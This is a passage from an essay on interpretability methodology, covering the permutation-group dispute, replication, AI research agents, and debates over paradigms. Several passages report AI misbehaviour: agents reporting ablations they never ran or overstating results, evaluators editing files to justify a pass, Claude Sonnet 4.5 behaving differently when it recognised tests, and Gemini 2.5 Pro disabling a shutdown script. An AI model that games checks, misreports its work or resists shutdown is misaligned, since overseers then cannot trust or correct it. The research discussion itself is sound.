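Pythia meets most of these criteria better than GPT-2 small does, and several teams have already studied it, which makes their results much easier to combine than if each had picked a different network. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which Pythia-160M prefers the wrong name in sentences that repeat one. The preference appeared in all nine variants tested, three with a different seed, three with the training data in a different order and three with different initial weights. In every variant, replacing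 the second occurrence of the repeated name weakened the preference. Tigges et al. and He et al. also studied how Pythia-160M handles repeated names. Together, the three studies suggest that the early mistake and the later algorithm are stable features of this model, while which heads are involved, and how many, varies.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because it conflicts with low cost and openness. The most capable models are large, and most of their developers don't release the weights. Pythia lacks grouped query attention, but Venkatesh says most deployed frontier models use it or something similar. If Venkatesh is right about its effect, researchers who standardised on Pythia would come to expect diffuse circuits that today's models don't have. They could also make the opposite error, since small models may solve simple tasks with tidy algorithms that larger models replace.

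Automation could make the choice of network less important, because researchers could run the same search on any model they cared about. *CircuitKIT* (2026) did this for IOI and greater-than in six model families, changing only the model's name. All twelve resulting circuits recovered at least 91% of performance when tested by patching, but the search appeared to fail on Gemma when everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead. Running the search on many models is now easy, but researchers still have to decide whether two results agree. Trott answers the objection about automation in a similar way, arguing that researchers with data on many networks would have even more need of a vocabulary for the networks' similarities and differences.

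Studying a small set of networks would be safer than studying one. Researchers could work out a circuit in Pythia, where they can check it against other seeds and sizes, then predict which of Trott's five kinds of correspondence will hold in a family with a different architecture. For IOI, they might predict the same three steps in Qwen2.5 but make no prediction about the number of heads. If the prediction failed, they couldn't tell whether the architecture or the training was responsible. Venkatesh notes that separating the two would require matched models, trained the same way with and without grouped query attention.

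## Recording, repeating and reconciling findings

Researchers who study the same task in the same kind of network may still explain it differently. In 2023, two teams trained identical small networks on the same task and published conflicting accounts of the algorithm the networks learned. A third team reconciled the accounts in October 2024, twenty months after the first paper.

### One task, two explanations

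The task is to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five cards. There are 120 of them, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Together with this rule for combining them, they form what mathematicians call the group S5. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the result of doing y first and then x. It has a single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the main experiments. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

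Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every rearrangement, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. According to this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer z:

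score of z = trace of [ ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹ ]

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score because, for that answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix.

The detailed evidence came from one network. Two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in its output scores and almost all of its input weights. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the neurons' activations almost exactly. When they removed the directions that carried the larger of the two products, the loss rose from nearly zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Removing the other directions made no difference. They then trained networks on the same group and six others. All the networks seemed to use the same algorithm, but different random seeds led to different sets of representations.

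Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and concluded that the neurons don't multiply matrices at all. Instead, they check where individual cards go. One example neuron tests whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1:

| Position p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from y, if y moves the card in position 5 to p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
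| Number from x, if x moves the card in p to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when both refer to the same position p, meaning that y moves the card from position 5 to p and x then moves it to position 1. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which shows that the card ended up somewhere other than position 1. The neuron stays silent when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect that case. Whether a card from one position ends up in another is a separate question for each pair of starting and final positions, and the answers to all 25 questions together identify the rearrangement.

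All the rearrangements that move the card in position 5 to position 1 form a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the equivalent group for six cards. In most neurons, the numbers hardly varied within the cosets of some subgroup. If this account is right, reversing the sign of both numbers should do no harm, since they would still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin the network. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Stander and colleagues also made each neuron output the absolute value of its sum, so that it fired whenever the numbers failed to cancel. This should make it a better detector, and the loss fell as expected.

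### Why the two papers didn't settle it

The networks were the same, but the measurements weren't:

| | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of variation that representations explain | Variation of a neuron's numbers within a coset |
| What they removed | Directions across many neurons | Whole neurons |
| Networks | One in detail, then four seeds for each of seven groups and two architectures | 228, on two groups |
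| Left unexplained | How the neurons multiply matrices | How the neurons' outputs combine |

Each measure detects one kind of structure, so a good score on one is no evidence against the other account. Both teams also found that the parts they had identified were essential. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrices would also appear in a coset network, and proved that such a network's output scores would correlate with the trace in the formula above. But the teams' observations also conflicted. Chughtai and colleagues had reported recovering the product matrices, while Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, whose matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

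Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both descriptions are true of the same neurons. In the representation that networks learn most often for S5, apart from the simplest one, there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The matrix of each rearrangement permutes these vectors just as the rearrangement permutes the cards. The numbers that a neuron adds are:

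number from x = b · ρ(x)a

number from y = −a · ρ(y)b′

Here b and b′ are two of the five vectors, and a is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. Both numbers are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. But the matrices only map the five vectors to one another, so each number takes at most five values, as Stander and colleagues had found. The example neuron above fits this formula if the products of a with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

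In the new account, the neurons also work together in circuits, and a complete circuit has at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors. This explains why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The less common one needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

### Testing the reconciliation

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the margin by which that network scores the right answer above the others, and how much the real network's margin could differ. If the idealised network's margin is 10 and the real network's can differ by at most 4, the real network must be right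 too. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs also gives a guarantee, so an explanation is useful only if it gives one faster.

| Method, on 100 networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Five-vector explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest, which is why it averaged 50.4%. In many of the failures, the vector a differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier papers reported, so those properties weren't enough to explain how a network works. But a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated the explanation into a proof too pessimistically.

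Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weaker evidence for that explanation than they had seemed.

This case was easier to resolve because the networks were tiny, earlier teams had published their code, and everyone used the same set-up. The researchers were also in contact. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to worry about causing offence. Even so, the combined account covers only about half of the networks.

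### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues use this dispute as their main argument for supplementing peer review with continuous reviewing. Researchers could then question, repeat or extend a result at any time on a public platform.

The platform would store work that rarely becomes a paper, such as replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and small corrections. One example is a forum comment by a researcher who had applied causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit. The scrubbed circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than one would expect from the published faithfulness score, and the researcher wasn't sure how to interpret this. Somebody may have answered since, but a reader of the IOI paper would have no easy way to find out.

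Researchers would also use the platform to propose guidelines and debate them, citing stored experiments as evidence. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements, such as running a method on null baselines or trying several sets of prompts. They give the example of an invented audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes most checks, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recompute the effects with a logit difference, several components that had seemed important have little or negative effect, and the main claim fails.

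The last part of the proposal is a record that links each claim to the particular assumptions, plots and experiments it depends on, instead of to whole papers. If any of this support turned out to be wrong, everyone following the claim would get a warning. AI agents could help trace long chains of support, and people would check their work. In the permutation case, the claim that networks multiply matrices would have linked to the experiment that recovered the matrices, and Stander and colleagues' failure to find them would have appeared next to it. But people would have to choose the links, and Lan and colleagues concede that no such record can be complete.

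They cite precedents from other fields. MIAME, from 2001, sets out what biologists must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare it. GRADE is a system for rating how certain medical evidence is. MIAME seems the closer model for minimal guidelines, because researchers can agree on what to report before they agree on the best method. Better reporting probably wouldn't have prevented the permutation dispute, though. Stander and colleagues knew enough to copy the earlier set-up precisely, but neither team had a test that one explanation would pass and the other would fail.

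Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour about a study. They want guidelines to be one consideration among many, and think nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it. So far the platform is only a proposal.

### Who repeats experiments, and why so few do

ARBOR, a related project from David Bau's interpretability lab, lets people post research questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results. It helps people start new work, whereas Lan and colleagues' platform would focus on checking work and developing guidelines.

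In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for repeating AI safety experiments, and many of its most interesting results came from trying them on newer models. For example, Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning gave similar results with GPT-5.5. The organisation then planned a pilot in which one part-time undergraduate would rerun selected experiments when a new model came out, for up to about $5,000 per paper. Published code was often incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and writing up a replication could take longer than programming it. These examples mostly concern how models behave, not their circuits, but the practical lessons should carry over to interpretability.

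Researchers have little reason to check each other's findings. According to Lan and colleagues, checking a small part of someone's paper takes time away from publishing new ones and brings little prestige. A replication can become a paper if it finds a serious problem, as Miller and colleagues' re-test of the IOI circuit did, but one that merely confirms a result is much harder to publish. This biases the record, since readers can't tell a circuit that three teams have confirmed without publishing from one that nobody has checked. Lan and colleagues suggest giving researchers public profiles that credit them for reviews, replications and partial contributions, much as GitHub does for code. It is unclear whether employers would value these profiles.

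The field's discussions are also split between venues. Papers go to machine learning conferences, while much of the criticism appears on LessWrong, Discord and X. For instance, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing as a series of forum posts, and one of the method's developers later questioned the scores in a comment there. Conference reviewers who don't read the forum could easily miss both. Lan and colleagues see the open online community as an advantage because people already check each other's work in public, but they note that posts can disappear and newcomers may not know where to look.

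### When agents run the experiments

AI agents remove part of the problem because they can repeat experiments without needing a career reward. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments run entirely on computers, many claims can be tested by intervening on the model, and the software already exists. By 2025, Tan thought the bottleneck had shifted from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

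Some of the agents' mistakes are hard to spot in a written report. In one IOI study, an agent "validated" its circuit by checking whether the components were on a list, without running the model. Other agents reported ablations that weren't in their code.

To catch such errors, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that evaluates the code and data along with the report. It applies three tests:

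1. Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
2. Reproducibility: does the code run, and does another agent get the same results without seeing the original report?
3. Generalisability: does the finding hold for another model or new examples, and does the method work on a related task?

Bai and colleagues ran reproducibility and coherence checks on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating published studies and ten working on open questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems, because a single failed item counts, and the items include redundant code and errors that the research agent later fixed.

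Some failures were serious. An agent replicating the IOI study wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents remember the published conclusion, which would make famous results poor tests of whether an agent can replicate anything. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Human work had problems too, including a repository that lacked the code for two experiments in its paper.

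Three human experts evaluated the same projects with the same checklists, one expert per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its judgements agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% on average for versions that couldn't run code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project, and MechEvalAgent took about an hour or less.

The experts also co-wrote the paper and rated the system's evaluations themselves, so the 51 extra failures need independent confirmation. Some of these failures depend on how one reads the checklist. The system counted repeated blocks of code as redundant, for example, and the experts didn't. More worryingly, early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited the files they were evaluating to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues mostly solved this by restricting the evaluator's access to files and giving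 it stricter instructions.

MechEvalAgent would probably not have settled the permutation dispute. It might have shown whether the product matrices could be recovered, but explaining both sets of results required a new idea.

### Can models judge what is worth doing?

If experiments become easy to run, researchers also have to choose among many possible ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices for AI safety research in general. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

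The researchers themselves agreed about as often as they would by chance. Their preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time before the discussion and 49% after it, although the later figure was 68% for judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, so the benchmark covers the cases where experts agree most easily. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time.

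The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious attempt, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

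Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other tasks doesn't seem to help with this one. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match the researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

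## Whether the field is ready for standards

Kuhn would expect researchers in a field without a paradigm to disagree about which problems matter, as those who scored proposals for *TASTE* did. The lack of a paradigm is also the basic objection to the programme, because researchers need some theory of what to measure, as Coulomb's case illustrated. Without one, they could repeat an experiment on a hundred phenomena and measure the wrong thing each time.

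This objection could mean that comparing results across phenomena is pointless for now, or only that the field shouldn't yet commit to particular units, metrics and thresholds. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because a team can run one experiment on thirty behaviours and publish all the results without asking anyone else to adopt its settings.

### Candidates for a paradigm

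Tan thinks interpretability has several candidates for a paradigm, but that each falls short. Summarising Kuhn, Tan asks three things of a paradigm:

- **Good epistemics.** It explains the existing data very well, or follows from things we already believe.
- **Generality.** It applies accurately to cases that look different, as Newton's laws cover both planets and thrown objects.
- **Open-endedness.** Other people can build on it, through applications or through informative experiments.

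Tan scored the candidates out of five on each criterion. Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformers, which separates an attention head into its QK and OV circuits, scored highest, with 4.5 for epistemics and 5 for everything else. It follows from the architecture, so it covers every transformer. But Tan thinks it describes models at too low a level. A long list of matrix multiplications wouldn't show whether a model has goals, just as a complete account of an organism's chemistry wouldn't show whether the organism does.

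The superposition hypothesis got 3, 4 and 5. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works because most features rarely occur together. Polysemantic neurons are the main evidence, but they could have other causes. The success of sparse autoencoders is weak evidence too, because they might only be clustering the data. For example, if the data described a few species of animal, an autoencoder could find one feature per species and miss the underlying variables, such as leg length and tail length.

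Tan was harsher on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features are directions in activation space, and gave it 2 for generality and 2 for open-endedness. Some features form circles or other shapes instead. The hypothesis also predicts little in advance. If a researcher looks for a linear representation of some property and doesn't find one, the cause could be a bad dataset, an unsuitable model or a representation that isn't linear.

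These scores are a good reason not to standardise on features, but they aren't a reason to avoid repeated comparison. Activation patching relies on the additive structure described by the mathematical framework, the highest-scoring candidate. The field therefore has enough theory to run the same intervention on any transformer, but not to interpret every result. Repetition could also help test the linear hypothesis. A single failed search could be due to bad data, but that would be an unlikely explanation if the same five properties out of fifty failed across several models and datasets.

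### An inherited paradigm in crisis

Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* starts from the opposite view. Interpretability took its main concepts from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the ideas that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation. Its methods also resemble those of neuroscience. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel used the stimuli that most excite a neuron to show its function, and neuroscientists test causes by burning, cooling or stimulating tissue. In both fields, finding a neuron that responds to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston or Donald Trump, counts as a contribution.

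Sharkey admits that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning. Its inheritance from computational neuroscience isn't a strong point in its favor either, since that field hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure at all. That wave ran into trouble with polysemantic neurons, although neuroscientists had been describing similar neurons since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with a detailed study of superposition, and sparse autoencoders became its main tool. In 2025 Sharkey thought that this wave had entered a crisis too, because of seven anomalies:

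- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and it is unclear how to identify them or where they end.
- Features have a geometry that the theory doesn't explain.
- Small autoencoders miss features, while the features in larger ones aren't basic units.
- Features split into narrower ones as autoencoders grow, and a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one has absorbed part of its job.
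- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or heads.
- Autoencoder features have had mixed results on practical tasks.

Sharkey's suggested way out is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations:

weights = component 1 + component 2 + … + component n

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for components that meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. We can split it into one component that does the doubling and another that does the tripling. On the input (1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 0), and removing the tripling component changes nothing. In a language model, removing a component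 that stores the fact that the sky is blue should not change the output on any text that doesn't use that fact.

In theory, this deals with several of the anomalies. A feature becomes any property of the input that activates a component. No mechanism can be missing, because the components must add up to the whole network, and this requirement also limits how finely they can split. A component can also span several layers. But Sharkey acknowledged that the existing methods weren't scalable or robust enough to show any of this convincingly in practice. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) still described two versions of the method as a promising alternative, which is encouraging but isn't experimental evidence.

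If Sharkey is right, the argument that interpretability must wait for a paradigm rests on a false premise. Researchers also needed repeated comparisons to find some of the anomalies. For example, they couldn't have seen features split without training autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. The crisis is therefore a reason to keep comparing, but not a reason to make autoencoder features the standard unit. It should also make us cautious about using attention heads as the unit, because a list of heads can't show a mechanism spread across several of them as one unit. Researchers who keep their prompts and raw measurements could at least reanalyse them if the units change.

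### Rigorous measurement of the wrong thing

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn warned against relying on metrics too early. Biologists discovered cells long before anyone could usefully count white blood cells in cancer research. Most scientists train in mature fields, where people already know what the standard measurements mean, so they may bring the wrong instincts to a young field.

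A single number can hide most of the data. Olah and Jermyn illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. When plotted, one is a loose cloud around a line, another is a smooth curve, and a third is a vertical stack of points with one outlier.

They also give an example from their own work on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and their team tried a version based on tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers later inspected the features themselves, they realised the statistics were misleading. More runs and smaller error bars wouldn't have helped, because the statistics didn't measure what the team cared about.

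Olah and Jermyn add that a single number works best for choosing between a few known hypotheses. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against a particular rival theory. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible energy sources for the sun would have left out nuclear reactions, and no measurement that distinguished between the listed sources would have supplied the missing one.

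Olah and Jermyn propose judging qualitative results by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that must come from the object under study rather than from measurement or another source. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was far too detailed to be noise or a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first. Olah and Jermyn think the weights between curve detectors pass this test. Some saliency maps fail it because most of their structure comes from the original image.

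A striking pattern can show that something exists, but not how common it is or which explanation of it is right. In the permutation dispute, both teams found real structure in the same kind of network but disagreed about the algorithm. Answering these questions requires comparison. Olah and Jermyn are open to metrics, but want researchers to develop them from close inspection and treat them sceptically at first. So they object to fixing standards too soon, and a comparative study could meet much of that objection by publishing the result for every prompt and having someone inspect a random sample. For the IOI circuit, this would have exposed the outliers that Miller and colleagues later found.

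*Understanding deep learning isn't a leaderboard sport* gives another reason for caution. People who build more capable models can tolerate weak statistics because public benchmarks eventually expose bad ideas, but interpretability has no comparable benchmark for whether someone has understood a network. The post cites a study in which researchers applied standard neuroscience tools to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is fully known, and got plausible explanations that missed how the chip works.

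A reader suggested testing methods on networks that contain a known algorithm, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does with one of its models. The post's author agreed that this was valuable but noted that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, or whether a network forced to learn a particular algorithm resembles an ordinary one. Comparing methods on networks with known algorithms is still informative, but a high score doesn't mean a method will work elsewhere.

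### Goals instead of standards

Some researchers would organise the field around practical goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Nanda presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards making advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

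The team's main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

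Google DeepMind says it was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it compared by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a somewhat lower error implied. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

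This is an example of a standard that came too soon. Researchers could compare autoencoders precisely, but on a measure whose importance was unclear. But the pragmatic position also conflicts with repeated comparison itself.

First, the team doesn't recommend exploring freely in toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because the findings may be quirks that don't generalise. Second, it wants researchers to use the simplest method that works on each problem, while a comparative programme needs the same method everywhere. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team just read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt said clearly that shutdown took priority, so a patching experiment would have been a waste of time.

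The first worry has some support, since the relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads changes with model size. But the three steps of the IOI algorithm recurred in Pythia models of several sizes, so some findings from small models do generalise. The second worry is about priorities. A researcher who wants to fix a particular problem in a current model probably shouldn't start by studying thirty comparable circuits, but studying them could still teach us something about networks.

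Proxy tasks are also metrics and have the usual weaknesses. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score very well while missing strategic deception. The team recommends continually looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, and changing the proxy when they do. It also accepts a simple prediction, such as the effect of a particular intervention, as a proxy task if the prediction could turn out to be wrong. Researchers comparing many behaviours could make such a prediction for each one.

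### The defence of full understanding

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding a model, which Google DeepMind gave up. Programmers can find a bug by printing out a few values at a time, but a proper debugger often shows them that they had made several wrong assumptions. Gao expects full understanding to help in the same way, especially when two hypotheses fit the model's outward behaviour equally well. Understanding should also last longer than a fix found by trial and error, because someone who switches settings until a program works doesn't know when it will break again.

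Gao disputes that this work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with what their explanations predict, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much the model's performance suffers. Every current technique scores zero on the strongest such tests, so researchers use weaker ones and should make them stricter over time. Because the field expects to revise this standard, it avoids much of the danger of fixing one early. But researchers have little incentive to meet stricter standards, because few want to publish a circuit that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than the last one.

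As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit with recent work at OpenAI. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't cover the MLP blocks. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, the OpenAI researchers trained new models to be sparse, while the IOI circuit describes a model not designed to be interpretable. Gao expects the approach to extend to existing models, but until it does, the difference mostly shows that some networks are easier to explain than others.

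One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is probably impossible because an AI system contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind. To be sure of even one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Backup heads and negative heads already make weaker guarantees difficult.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answers the pragmatists with the example of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, the artisans of Murano were using glass to make spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo improved the magnification of the new spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold, and the Venetian Senate valued it for spotting distant ships. Then Galileo pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo hoped to inform the great debates of his time.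 Bau agreed and added a passage on Copernicus. The corrected story fits Kuhn better, since Galileo already had a theory to guide where he looked. However, it is only one famous success, so it doesn't show how often such curiosity leads to discoveries.

Others think practical metrics will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is right about something important but also misses something.

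Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants deeper theory, more practical successes and analyses of phenomena that people care about. Potts concedes that interpretability still lacks a clear success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, developers, as far as the public knows, found and fixed the problem without using a circuit. Even so, Potts basically wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic" way.

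These are arguments for keeping long-term research alive, and repeated comparison is only one kind of long-term research. If Potts is right, requiring everyone to use the same experiment would be a mistake. But these arguments give no reason to think that researchers who do use the same experiment would learn less from it.

### Twenty questions with nature

Experimental psychologists have been having a similar argument since Newell (1973) published *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, a commentary on the papers of a symposium. Newell admired the papers but couldn't see how their findings would combine. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that they hoped to answer, such as whether the mind processes information serially or in parallel. Each new phenomenon led to many experiments, but the questions never seemed to get settled. For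 example, psychologists had written hundreds of papers over 18 years on how people report sounds played into both ears at once, and they were still proposing new explanations.

Newell's complaint is a problem for the view that a paradigm is what is missing. The participants already shared one, since they all treated the mind as an information-processing system. Newell said explicitly that the lack of such a view wasn't the problem, and he blamed two other things.

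The first was that people can do the same task by different methods, and experimenters then average over those methods. Suppose ten people each learn a task suddenly, one on each of ten trials. The group's average rises smoothly by ten percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually. In a real example from the symposium, people first appeared to need 66 milliseconds per extra dot to tell how many dots they saw. After the experimenter set aside the trials with eye movements and looked at a single subject, the figure was 25 milliseconds. Newell's rule was "Never average over methods". Circuit researchers break it whenever they average over prompts that a model handles in different ways, as Rai and colleagues did deliberately when they mixed two tasks.

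The second problem was that later papers used only a rough summary of each result, such as which side of an either-or question it supported, so readers couldn't tell whether two experiments had measured the same thing. "The circuit is sparse" would be such a summary if it were reported without the ablation, the metric and the prompts.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, direct many studies at one complex task such as chess, or keep their varied small experiments and build a single program to perform all of them. He approved of the 59 phenomena and hoped their number would double in ten years, but he objected to the assumption that small experiments add up without anyone working to combine them.

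Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because GPT-2 small is already a single system that performs many tasks. But their explanations of how it performs those tasks also need to fit together. Newell criticised a well-known model of memory because it used separate control processes for each task. An account of mover heads would have the same flaw if it needed new assumptions for every behaviour.

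### Integrative experiment design

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024) revives Newell's complaint for the social and behavioural sciences. It argues that researchers combine findings inefficiently, if at all. Larger experiments and better replication won't solve this, because experiments done under different conditions often aren't comparable.

In the proposed alternative, integrative experiment design, researchers list the dimensions along which experiments on a question could differ, sample from the possible combinations, and develop theories that account for how the results vary across them. For circuits, the dimensions could be the prompts, the ablation, the metric, the unit, the model and the random seed. With five options for each, there are 15,625 possible experiments, so researchers would have to sample. Unlike a fixed standard, this design varies the settings on purpose,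 so a poor choice for one setting would affect only some of the results.

The article attracted 31 commentaries. *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) sorts the critics by whether they doubt that the problem exists or that the proposed solution would work. Kellen and colleagues doubted the problem, arguing that separate experiments on human memory have produced a consistent body of knowledge. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that memory researchers are unusually good at linking their results because they share experimental tasks, such as free recall, and that even they struggle to integrate their findings. On either account, shared tasks seem to have helped memory research.

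Another critic, Baron, argued that experiments should show that an effect exists, not how general it is. The reply is that in a system with many interacting causes, almost every plausible effect exists to some degree under some conditions. In patching, too, replacing almost any head's output will change the logits slightly, so the useful questions are how large the effect is and when it occurs.

Mandel feared that behaviour might depend on so many factors that nothing generalises. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that it would be better to discover this than to assume otherwise. The same reply applies to Shlegeris's suspicion that behaviours with simple explanations are exceptions.

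Several critics focused on the list of dimensions. Olsson and Galesic pointed out that a list drawn from past studies would inherit those studies' biases. Dubova and colleagues worried that any predetermined list could be premature and discourage people from looking for new dimensions. Olah and Jermyn's objection to early metrics is similar. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that the list should stay open, so that researchers can look for a missing dimension when experiments with identical settings give systematically different results, and drop a dimension if changing its setting never matters.

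This rule would work well for some problems in circuit research. A team that recorded only the task would find different IOI circuits for names and for letters, and would learn to record the vocabulary too. But the rule detects only factors that vary between experiments. If every team used attention heads as their unit of analysis and the real mechanisms were spread across heads, their results could agree perfectly without identifying those mechanisms. Integrative design therefore makes it less likely that the field will fix standards too soon, but every team could still share the same mistaken concept.

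That is one reason to take Tsvetkova's *Experiment commensurability does not necessitate research consolidation* seriously. Tsvetkova supports making experiments more comparable but has reservations about research by large teams and wants to preserve independent work and adversarial debate. In the permutation dispute, the shared set-up made the disagreement visible, but it took an independent team with a different measurement to find the cosets.
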